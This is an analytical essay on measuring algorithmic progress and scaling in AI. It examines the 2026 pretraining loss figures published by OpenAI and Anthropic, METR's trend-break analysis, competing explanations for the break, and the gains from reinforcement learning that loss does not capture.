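Anson Ho, first author on the 2024 estimate, now guesses in Epoch AI's article that efficiency improves about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. At that rate, the best training run length in the earlier calculation falls from 8.6 months to 4.6. Ho doubts the obvious interpretation of his number, because a tenfold gain every year would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out nearly six years earlier and has a fairly similar design.

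### Methods that are worth more at larger scale

A method that barely helps a small model can be valuable in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing well-known improvements from a small transformer one at a time. Most improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested made the transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older type of network, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7.

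They then trained both types at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the transformer's reducible loss fell faster. Its exponent for compute was 0.093, compared with 0.067 for the LSTM. The consequence for efficiency takes one line of algebra. If the old method's reducible loss falls as C^(−a) and the new one's as C^(−b), the old method needs compute proportional to C^(b/a) to match the new one, so the efficiency gain grows as

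C^(b/a − 1)

With these exponents, the efficiency gain grows as C^0.39, so it increases by a factor of 2.4 for every tenfold increase in compute. This is consistent with the measurements, in which the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a reducible loss of 3.4 nats and 29 times as efficient at 2.5 nats.

Scale dependence doesn't require a different exponent. The switch from Kaplan's division of compute to Chinchilla's is another example, because the error in the old recipe grew with the budget. By the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive from Hoffmann's constants, the better division was worth a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.4 at 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴. (This assumes that developers would have followed Kaplan's advice exactly, and many may not have.)

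Extending these results to the typical compute of notable models in 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012, or 2.1 times a year. The transformer and the better division of compute account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady series of inventions may therefore have come from using these two at ever larger scale.

The evidence for the exact total is weak. The team extrapolated from runs of around 10¹⁷ FLOP to 10²², and changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% can put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even when the curves still match the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues submitted to a 2026 conference gave a total of 6,930. LSTMs might also have done better if researchers had spent years tuning them, as they did with transformers. The direction of the result is more believable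 than its size because the gap already widened within the range the team measured.

Scale dependence also means that the measured rate of progress depends on the older method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers, each with a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. A forecaster who extrapolates a transformer's scaling law has already included its steeper slope, so adding a yearly gain measured against an older method would count the same gain twice.

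### How scale dependence biases a forecast

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, shows the problem with an invented example in which a mixture of experts is worth a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵. If researchers discover it while runs are small and measure its value after runs have grown, they will credit the algorithm with a fourfold gain, most of which came from the additional compute. The measurement is correct for the larger runs, but it is misleading when used to predict progress in a period when compute hardly grows.

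Davidson asks what would happen if AI systems took over AI research while the supply of chips stayed nearly fixed, but the same bias affects any forecast in which compute slows down. He thinks it is small in practice, because companies probably compare each model with methods from only a few months or a year before. In another invented example, a company trains a model in 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and one in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. There are two ways to calculate the gain from the new algorithms:

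| Compute used with the 2026 algorithms | Compute the 2025 algorithms would need to match it | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.3 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.5 |

The second row applies if compute stops growing, and the usual method overstates its figure by a third. Across a thousandfold increase in compute, the difference could be much larger, so comparisons with methods from a decade ago are a very unreliable guide to next year.

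### Better data or better models

"Algorithmic progress" usually includes better training text, which could account for most of it. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that it does, mainly from experience, and admitted to having little detailed evidence. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested the claim experimentally.

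For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of the open model OLMo 2. The text collections ranged from about 9 billion tokens of web pages linked on Reddit to a much larger set that a trained classifier had filtered for usefulness. They combined recipes and texts from different years and trained the resulting models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Losses on different training texts aren't comparable, so they compared the models by average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

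At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the oldest text to the newest was worth a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest was worth a 3.7-fold increase. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding an effect for the text to an effect for the recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the two gains multiply, they were worth a 44-fold increase in compute over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

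Patel and Han give several reasons why their result may not apply to large models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits a lot from carefully chosen text. A large one can absorb more text, including mediocre text, and strict filtering would leave too little, forcing the developer to repeat the same material dozens of times. Improvements to models may also matter more at scale, since many of them keep very large runs stable and fast, a benefit that doesn't appear in a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP. They also didn't test text written by other models, which companies now use widely.

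Data filtering can raise benchmark scores by removing text that doesn't help with the benchmarks, without making the model any better at predicting ordinary writing. Forecasters therefore can't count a twelvefold efficiency gain on multiple-choice questions as twelve times the compute in a scaling law for loss.

The published rates measure quite different things, which explains some of the disagreement between them:

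| Estimate | What it measures | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss of published models, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, extrapolated from small experiments, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times |
| Patel and Han | Benchmark scores of small models, 2019–2025 | 1.9 times |
| MIRI | Cost of catching up on test scores, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |
| Anson Ho's personal guess | All training, early 2026 | 10 times |

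The lower figures are the better starting point for forecasting pretraining loss, because the higher ones include post-training, which can raise scores without changing that loss.

### A shift or a steeper curve

Most theories of the exponent suggest that better algorithms shift the loss curve sideways without making it steeper. The published models don't settle whether this is right. Ho and colleagues tried versions of their formula in which the exponents changed over time, and these fit the data almost as well as the version in which only efficiency improved.

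Controlled experiments are more informative. When Gundlach and colleagues removed the main improvements since 2017 from their transformer, its exponent fell only slightly, from 0.093 to 0.089. An older optimizer gave nearly the same slope as the current one. They conclude that these improvements shift the curve without changing its slope. If the small difference in exponents is real, however, the gain from the newer methods grows by about 11% with every tenfold increase in compute, and by a factor of 2.3 from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

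Better data might have the opposite effect. If Patel and Han are right that large models benefit less from careful filtering, the curves for old and new text converge as compute grows, and part of the gain measured in small models disappears at the scale that companies use.

To tell whether a new method shifts the loss curve or makes it steeper, a developer has to train the old and new methods at several scales, tune each one at every scale, and measure the losses on the same held-out text. If the old method needs a constant multiple of the new method's compute to reach the same loss, the curve has shifted, and if that multiple grows with scale, the new curve is steeper, at least over the range tested. The runs need to cover several tenfold increases in compute, and small runs aren't enough, since Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances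 needed a lot of compute to develop and confirm.

Davidson's comparison would take less compute for a company that already has last year's scaling curve, because it only has to train one more model, using this year's methods and last year's compute. In his example, which uses invented numbers, that run takes a third of the new model's compute, and the efficiency gain rises from 2.5 to 3.3 as compute triples. The formula for the efficiency gain, applied in reverse, implies that the new exponent would be about 26% larger than the old one. Davidson has called on AI companies to publish the real numbers.

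## What the loss figures published by OpenAI and Anthropic show

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the losses of their base models over several years but not the compute used to train each one, so the figures alone don't show how loss changed with compute. OpenAI's losses fell slowly until early 2026 and then much faster, and researchers disagree about the cause. Much of the disagreement is about whether the fast year or the slow years before it need explaining.

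### OpenAI's losses and the abilities that came with them

Pachocki published the losses of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase. He gave rounded values for the early ones, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese AI news outlet, lists more exact values for several others:

| Model | Release | Loss of its base model (nats per token) |
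|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Internal model | unreleased, November 2026 | 0.732 |

The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by 0.08 nats, and then the decline almost stopped. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, was hardly better. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. Losses began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.5 was about level with GPT-4.5.

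Pachocki also wrote that transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared at losses below 0.8, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and at a loss of about 0.76, solutions began to appear one after another in the company's Slack threads. Pachocki did not name the model that produced them. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw guesses that it was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining, which fits the value in the table.

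Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He also thinks pretraining research could bring an "avalanche" of advances like the one in mathematics as soon as 2027, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, stresses that the range from 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation and that Pachocki does not know which abilities might appear there.

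The evidence for such thresholds is weak. OpenAI matched abilities to losses after seeing what each model could do, and its post-training was improving over the same years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

The figures also don't show how hard the next range of losses will be to reach, because the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code is unknown. The compute needed to improve on the internal model's loss of 0.732 can be estimated with Besiroglu's compute exponent of 0.178. If the irreducible loss is 0.50, reaching 0.70 takes 2.3 times the effective compute, and reaching 0.68 takes 4.2 times. If it is 0.65, the same losses take 16 and about 280 times the effective compute. The irreducible loss could also be 0.70, in which case no amount of compute would get a model to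 0.68.

Pachocki published his post to propose that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior. It announced no agreement or threshold. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such limits would help but prefer other ways of slowing AI down. They argue that a developer could make a model's loss look worse without making the model weaker, and could store up better algorithms to use all at once if the limit were lifted. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but has similar doubts about using it as a limit.

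### A trend that breaks in February 2026

Two days after Pachocki's post, Cotra and Denain, with Cunningham, published METR's analysis of the figures. They plotted each loss against the model's release date and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The second line has a slope of 0.156 nats a year, 7.1 times as steep as the first line's 0.022. They left the internal model out of the fit.

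Giving the ratio to a decimal place greatly overstates its certainty. METR fitted a line with one bend, which has four adjustable numbers (two slopes, a date and a level), to only about a dozen points, few of them after the bend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR found a speed-up of roughly four to ten times when it fitted the trend in other ways.

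GPT-4.5 illustrates the difficulty. If METR's second line is extended back from GPT-6.2 Astra, it starts at a loss of about 0.88 in February 2026, but GPT-4.5 had already reached 0.876 a year earlier. OpenAI's next models went back up to about 0.90, so part of the later fall only returned the loss to GPT-4.5's level. About five sixths of the drop from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra was below that level.

Even a fourfold speed-up conflicts with the simplest forecast. Under a scaling law with a floor E, the loss falls each year at a speed of

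r × ln g × (L − E)

where r is the exponent for compute, as before, and g is the yearly growth factor of effective compute. With a constant g, the decline slows as the reducible loss shrinks. With a floor of 0.50, for example, a decline of 0.022 a year at a loss of 0.90 should slow to 0.014 a year by the time the loss reaches 0.76. METR's second line is about 11 times as steep as that.

### How much effective compute the change implies

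The formula also shows how much g would have to change. The reducible loss is the same just before and just after the breakpoint, so if the exponent is also the same, a 7.1-fold rise in speed requires a 7.1-fold rise in ln g, which means raising g to the power of 7.1. If effective compute had been growing fivefold a year before the break, it would have had to grow about 92,000-fold a year afterward, far more than any combination of new chips and new methods provides.

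So the growth before the break must have been much slower than fivefold, at least as measured by the losses of the models OpenAI released. The losses themselves give an estimate. At METR's two slopes, a loss of 0.88 at the breakpoint implies 0.902 a year earlier and 0.724 a year later. The effective compute needed for each step depends on the assumed floor and exponent:

| Assumed floor | Exponent for compute | Growth in the year before the break | Growth in the year after |
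|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 (Kaplan's) | 1.6 times | 50 times |
| 0.30 | 0.178 (Besiroglu's) | 1.2 times | 5.8 times |
| 0.50 | 0.178 | 1.4 times | 19 times |
| 0.60 | 0.178 | 1.5 times | 97 times |
| 0.60 | 0.155 (Hoffmann's) | 1.6 times | 190 times |
| 0.70 | 0.178 | 1.9 times | 82,000 times |

The last column is nearly useless without a value for the floor. Raising the floor from 0.30 to 0.60 changes the figure from about 6 to about 100, and the published losses are compatible with both floors. At a floor of 0.60, replacing Besiroglu's exponent with Hoffmann's doubles the figure.

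The column for the earlier year is much steadier, and it is surprisingly low. Training compute for the largest models grew about fivefold a year over this period, and adding even the lower estimates of algorithmic progress would bring growth in effective compute to at least tenfold a year. At tenfold growth and with a floor of 0.50, a loss of 0.88 would have fallen by 0.13 nats in one year, which is close to METR's new slope. On these assumptions, the scaling law fits 2026 fairly well but doesn't explain why OpenAI's losses barely moved between 2023 and 2025.

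Part of the answer is probably that developers can use improved methods to make a model cheaper instead of better. GPT-4o had almost the same loss as GPT-4 but cost customers much less to use. Patel and Han write that leading companies train their models on up to 100 times as much text per parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends. The table assumes that developers divide their compute between parameters and text to get the lowest loss, so it underestimates the compute of a company that doesn't.

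The exponents are also borrowed. Researchers measured them on web text with other tokenizers, and OpenAI's code may have a different one.

### Delayed gains and a jump in compute

gw's explanation starts from the slow years. It was widely known, gw writes, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That is almost exactly when METR's line bends. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied two years of ordinary human research together, and then trained larger models on computing capacity it already had but hadn't been using for pretraining. About five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so there was time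 for at least one bigger run.

gw doesn't claim that this is certainly right, but calls it the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat, and criticizes METR for leaving it out. The announcement in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* fits this account, since it presents the model as the product of years of research and large investments in pretraining. (An announcement written to sell a model is weak evidence by itself.)

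The losses give better support. OpenAI's loss fell from 0.91 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 0.732 for the internal model in November 2026. With Besiroglu's exponent and a loss floor of 0.50, that drop requires 25 times the effective compute, or growth of 2.4 times a year. With a floor of 0.60, the growth is 3.7 times a year. Both rates are below the growth in physical compute alone, so OpenAI's average progress over the whole period was unremarkable unless the floor is close to 0.70, which would imply growth of 18 times a year.

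If gw is right, the decline in loss should slow when the backlog runs out. It hasn't slowed so far. The internal model's loss is 0.029 nats below GPT-6.2 Astra's, although OpenAI dates both to the same month. One more model is too little evidence to tell whether the backlog is running out.

Whether compute alone could explain the fall in loss depends on the floor. According to a comment in *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, training compute would keep rising into 2026, when companies would complete their first one-gigawatt sites, such as OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas. By Ord's figure, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With a floor of 0.50 and the methods of 2023, reaching GPT-6.2 Astra's loss would take about 13 times as much, or 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used twice that for Grok 4 in 2025. A floor of 0.60 raises the requirement to 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is still conceivable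 for a company of OpenAI's size, but a floor of 0.70 raises it to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than such a company could conceivably have used.

OpenAI hasn't said how much compute it used, so this only shows that a jump in compute could have been enough. The main reason to doubt that OpenAI made such a jump is a statement by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect. He said that the 2026 Claude models trained on less than 10²⁶ FLOP include some that advanced the state of the art, and that many used far less. If Anthropic could reach the frontier with so little compute, OpenAI may not have needed a very large training run either.

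### Better algorithms and help from AI

Kaplan attributes Anthropic's gains mainly to algorithms. According to 机器之心's account of his article, algorithms have improved so fast that a model's total training compute is now a much worse guide to its abilities than its pretraining loss. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP on a single run. Compute would still matter a great deal for experiments, generating training text and reinforcement learning.

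He and McCandlish know the real numbers for Anthropic, so this is the best evidence for the algorithmic explanation, but Anthropic's loss curve bends much less than OpenAI's. Steady algorithmic progress also can't produce a break. At the 1.9-fold yearly gain that Patel and Han measured, a sudden change would require OpenAI to adopt several years' worth of improvements at once, which is gw's hypothesis.

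The distinction between algorithms and compute may not be clear. Some improvements to model design matter mainly because they keep very large training runs stable. If OpenAI made such an improvement in early 2026, it could be counted as either better algorithms or more compute.

A more consequential possibility is that AI systems sped up the research. According to a summary by 虎嗅网, OpenAI published some evidence for this on November 18, 2026. In March, AI agents completed 23% of tasks that would take one of its researchers two to four hours, without help. In October, they completed 46%. One researcher who worked on GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining said a key insight came from discussions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Another said an idea for an algorithm worked only after Codex suggested a change. In a separate assessment that month, METR estimated that the general capability of Anthropic's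 models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Its researchers thought AI assistance was probably an important cause but couldn't rule out others.

AI assistance can't easily explain the break itself, because a model released in February or March 2026 depended on research from 2025, when agents were weaker than the ones that failed three quarters of those tasks in March. It more plausibly explains the later part of the decline, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and the internal model. But two researchers' recollections show only that Codex contributed ideas to that work, not how much longer it would have taken without Codex.

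This cause matters most for forecasts. If better models speed up the research that produces the next ones, the decline in loss could continue or get steeper. A backlog or a single jump in compute would produce one large improvement, and then the decline would slow again.

### Code, tokenizers and a small test set

The remaining explanations suggest that the models improved less than the chart implies. Toby Ord raised two of them.

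OpenAI tests its models on code, and recent models have probably trained on more code, which would make their loss on this test fall faster than their loss on other writing. Raschka lists the share of code in the training text among the unglamorous choices from which developers may still gain. Training on more code does make a model better at code, but the improvement would be a poor measure of general ability.

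Ivanov's results partly address Ord's concern. Losses on code, web text and a miscellaneous mix were strongly correlated, and his conclusions about how fast 19 open reasoning models improve at a given loss were nearly the same whichever loss he used. He takes this as a sign that the choice of code doesn't matter much. But the correlation across models doesn't rule out Ord's concern, because losses on code and web text could rank the models in the same order even if the loss on code fell twice as fast. The 19 models also came from other companies, whose training mix may not have changed as OpenAI's did.

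The tokenizer is a less likely explanation because it changed at the wrong time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, and OpenAI switched to o200k with GPT-4o in 2024, almost two years before the break. The switch could still have made the earlier trend look too flat. Suppose that o200k splits OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens. The same total error is then spread over fewer tokens, so GPT-4 would have scored 0.958 with o200k instead of 0.91, and GPT-4o's improvement on it would have been 0.054 nats instead of 0.006. Spreading the hidden improvement over the roughly three years before the break would raise the old rate of decline from 0.022 to about 0.038 nats a year and lower the speed-up from sevenfold to about fourfold. The 5% is invented, and OpenAI may already have corrected for the change. Expressing the losses in bits per byte would show whether the tokenizer affected the trend.

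Ord also worries that the shape of the curve might be an artifact of the measurement. OpenAI concedes that its held-out set is small. Don't Worry About the Vase considers an artifact possible but unlikely, and a rough calculation supports that view, at least for random error. If the test set had only 100,000 tokens, and the difference between two models' losses on a single token had a standard deviation of 1 nat, the standard error of the average difference would be 1/√100,000, or about 0.003 nats. Tokens from the same file are not independent, so the true error could be several times larger, but it would still be small compared with the 0.14-nat difference between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

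A small set can also be unrepresentative, and this kind of calculation would not reveal that. One company's codebase has its own conventions and libraries, and a model could get much better at predicting them without improving equally on other code.

Together, these problems could shrink the speed-up considerably. They are less likely to account for the fall in loss since early 2026, because OpenAI would have had to change its training mix or its measurement very abruptly in the same few months.

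### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan's article of December 4 provides a second series, which 机器之心 reports in detail:

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
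| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

These losses are about a third of OpenAI's, but the two sets can't be used to compare how well the models predict, because the companies used different test texts and tokenizers. The slopes in nats aren't comparable either, since a drop of 0.01 may be harder to achieve on one text than on another. The safest comparison is between earlier and later rates within each series.

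In an update to its analysis, METR wrote that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. It suggested that the contrast comes partly from earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling, as Techkoll reports.

How much faster depends on which models count. From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, the loss fell by 0.020 a year. The next rate depends on the release date of Fable 5.2, the best released model. 机器之心 gives September, while Anthropic's own announcement dates from November. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, the loss fell at a rate of 0.031 a year by the first date and 0.022 by the second. Ending with the November internal model instead gives 0.043 a year, about twice the earlier rate. METR excluded OpenAI's internal model from its fit, so the released models are the fairer comparison, and their decline sped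 up by a factor of about 1.5 at most. (Rates between two endpoints are cruder than a fitted line, and five to seven months is a short period.)

Even a constant rate of decline would be faster than a scaling law predicts for steady growth in effective compute. If the floor of Anthropic's text were 0.15, for example, the reducible loss would have fallen by 15% a year up to Mythos Preview. From there to Fable 5.2, it would have fallen by 28% a year with the September date or 21% with the November date. The acceleration is much smaller than OpenAI's with either date.

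The contrast between the companies favors gw's explanation. Anthropic had no long pause in its pretraining gains, and its released models show no comparable jump. If AI assistance or some widely known new method had caused OpenAI's break, Anthropic's curve should have bent about as sharply, since its researchers had AI agents too. Anthropic's internal models complicate this argument, because they may be early signs of a speed-up that its released models don't yet show.

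Neither series shows how much more capable the models became. Standard capability indices show no break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss figures, and Kaplan stresses that large gains from reinforcement learning barely affect the loss.

### The missing compute figures

The most useful addition would be each model's training compute. On the day Pachocki published OpenAI's chart, Raschka asked for a version with FLOP on the horizontal axis. If that version showed the 2026 models further along the same curve as the earlier ones, more compute would explain the fall in loss. If it showed them below that curve, better algorithms or better training text would have to account for the gap.

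With Besiroglu's exponent and a floor of 0.50, the drop in loss from o3's 0.902 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 requires about 11 times the effective compute. Better methods account for almost none of that increase if OpenAI used ten times as much physical compute for the second model, but for a factor of nearly four if it used three times as much. The compute figures would have to cover pretraining alone, because a total that includes reinforcement learning would hide the relationship between compute and loss.

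Parameter and token counts would show whether OpenAI spent the slow years making models smaller and cheaper. The companies could also help readers estimate the floor more precisely by training a series of small models with one recipe, testing them on the same code, and publishing the losses. Even so, the floor fitted to DeepMind's runs remains uncertain with hundreds of models. Losses on ordinary prose, in bits per byte, would let readers test Ord's concern about code.

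The contribution of AI assistance would be harder to measure. Compute figures could show that algorithms improved faster in 2026, but not whether people or agents were responsible. To determine that, a company would need dated records of which improvements it adopted, how much each one lowered the loss, and what part AI systems played in finding it. The dates would also help evaluate gw's hypothesis. If OpenAI already had most of Spud's improvements in 2024 and 2025 but had not yet used them, the break in the curve marks when the company adopted them, not when research sped up.

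## Gains that pretraining loss does not record

OpenAI's models improved greatly from 2023 to late 2025, while their loss hardly changed. Don't Worry About the Vase credits this progress almost entirely to post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. A forecast based on loss alone would have missed most of the improvement. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning also have scaling patterns, but researchers know them much less precisely than the pretraining curve.

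### How ability can rise at a constant loss

Suppose that a base model solves some type of problem on 5% of attempts and that reinforcement learning, by making successful attempts more probable, raises the figure to 60%. On a collection of solutions of which 60% are right, the trained model's total loss per solution would be lower by

0.6 × ln(0.60/0.05) + 0.4 × ln(0.40/0.95) = 1.14 nats

If a solution is 1,000 tokens long and training changes only the balance between right and wrong solutions, the difference is about 0.001 nats per token. A twelvefold rise in the success rate would therefore barely show on a loss chart, even if the company measured the loss after reinforcement learning.

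Someone who can check the answers could also get better results from the untrained model by running more attempts. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of being right, 45 attempts give a 90% chance that at least one is right.

Longer reasoning helps for a different reason. A loss test measures how well a model predicts each next token of text it didn't write, without letting it write out intermediate steps first. A model might give "4,042" a low probability immediately after "47 × 86 =", but a high one after writing that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282. Its loss on the test is the same in both cases because its parameters haven't changed.

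### GPT-4o and o3

This limitation was Kaplan's main objection to using loss to measure capability. According to Techkoll, he wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly increased capability with almost no change in loss. The evidence comes from OpenAI's models. The table gives their losses and two sets of capability scores, one from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and one from Anthropic's internal version of it, the AECI, which 机器之心 reports. Epoch AI scores models on the ECI relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fixed at 130, and GPT-5, fixed at 150.

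| Model | Loss (nats per token) | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the loss fell by 0.002 nats while the score rose by 22 points on Anthropic's version and 18 on Epoch's. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored about 10 points lower, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

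Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their AECI scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

These comparisons combine the effects of reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and other changes in post-training. Some pairs of open models were released closer together. DeepSeek's R1, built on the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, came out less than a month later and scored 6.6 points higher on the ECI. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B. The one that reasons before answering scored 144.8, and the other scored 139.0. Both gaps are much smaller than the one between GPT-4o and o3, which also reflects almost a year of other improvements.

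### What these gains cost

The chart of o1's mathematics scores described earlier was one of a pair that OpenAI published in 2024. One plotted the score against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other plotted it against the compute used to answer each question. In both, the score rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Gains from pretraining follow the same pattern but are measured in nats instead of test scores.

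Toby Ord estimated from the charts that raising the score from 20% to 80% took about 100 times as much compute per answer, or about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. That is 30 points for every tenfold increase in compute per answer and 15 for every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning.

A score can't exceed 100%, so it is safer to extrapolate the odds of a right answer than to extend a straight line through the scores. Going from 20% to 80% raises the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. On Ord's figures, the odds grow as roughly the 0.6 power of compute per answer and the 0.3 power of training compute. If that trend held, another hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute would raise the score from 80% to 94%.

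In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord offers one reason reinforcement learning takes so much compute. Pretraining checks the model's prediction at every token, but in reinforcement learning a long task may end with only a pass or a fail, which carries at most one bit of information. METR let o3 use about 16 million tokens on each of its tasks, counting tokens read and written, and o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that it wrote about a million tokens per attempt. Training on such tasks would yield less than one bit per million tokens written.

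However, the number of bits doesn't measure their relevance. Most of the information in ordinary text concerns wording and incidental facts, while a pass-or-fail result concerns exactly the ability the developer wants. The low information rate helps explain why reinforcement learning needs so much compute, but it can't be converted directly into the compute needed per point on a test.

The 10,000-fold figure also comes from one model, one type of test and 2024 methods. Better methods can reduce the compute that reinforcement learning needs, as they have for pretraining, so the same rise in score may now take far less. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published the figures needed to check this.

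The effect of a large multiple also depends on the starting point. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing reinforcement learning compute tenfold adds only 9% to the total. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute multiplies the total by 5.5. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* contains a comment arguing that reinforcement learning had almost caught up with pretraining by the time of Grok 4 and possibly GPT-5. If so, the recent acceleration was a one-time effect that brought the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

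Results from 2026 don't yet show the slowdown that this argument implies. In Epoch AI's data, the best ECI score rose at 11.5 points a year between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Better base models contributed to the later rise, so it doesn't prove that gains from reinforcement learning kept their pace. Anthropic's releases are better evidence on that point. Between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in August, the loss fell only from 0.250 to 0.248, but the AECI score rose from 169.9 to 174.6. Opus 5.5 also scored 1.6 points higher than an internal model from August, despite having a higher loss (0.243 compared with 0.238), though the internal model may not have had its full post-training.

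### Paying once or on every use

A company pays for reinforcement learning once, however many people use the model, but it pays for longer reasoning on every question. By Ord's ratio, 100 times as much reinforcement learning gives about the same gain as ten times as much reasoning. Suppose the original reinforcement learning cost $1 million and each answer costs 10 cents. The company can then spend another $99 million once or another 90 cents per answer, and the two options cost the same after 110 million answers. More training is therefore cheaper for a popular assistant, while longer reasoning is cheaper for a problem that someone needs to solve only once.

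In practice, the two costs are hard to separate. Ord thinks that reinforcement learning helps mostly by teaching models to make good use of longer chains of thought, and that it helps less when the length of the answer is fixed. On this view, a developer that pays for the training also commits its customers to higher running costs. He therefore expects slower AI progress from added compute.

Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes the idea that recent progress depends on ever more expensive answers. In a comment on it, a reader suggests comparing how fast the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles with how fast the length of those tasks doubles. If, for example, task length doubled every four months and cost every six, then after a year models could do tasks eight times as long at four times the cost. Each hour of human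 work would cost half as much to automate, and the growth could continue for as long as customers had longer tasks to hand over.

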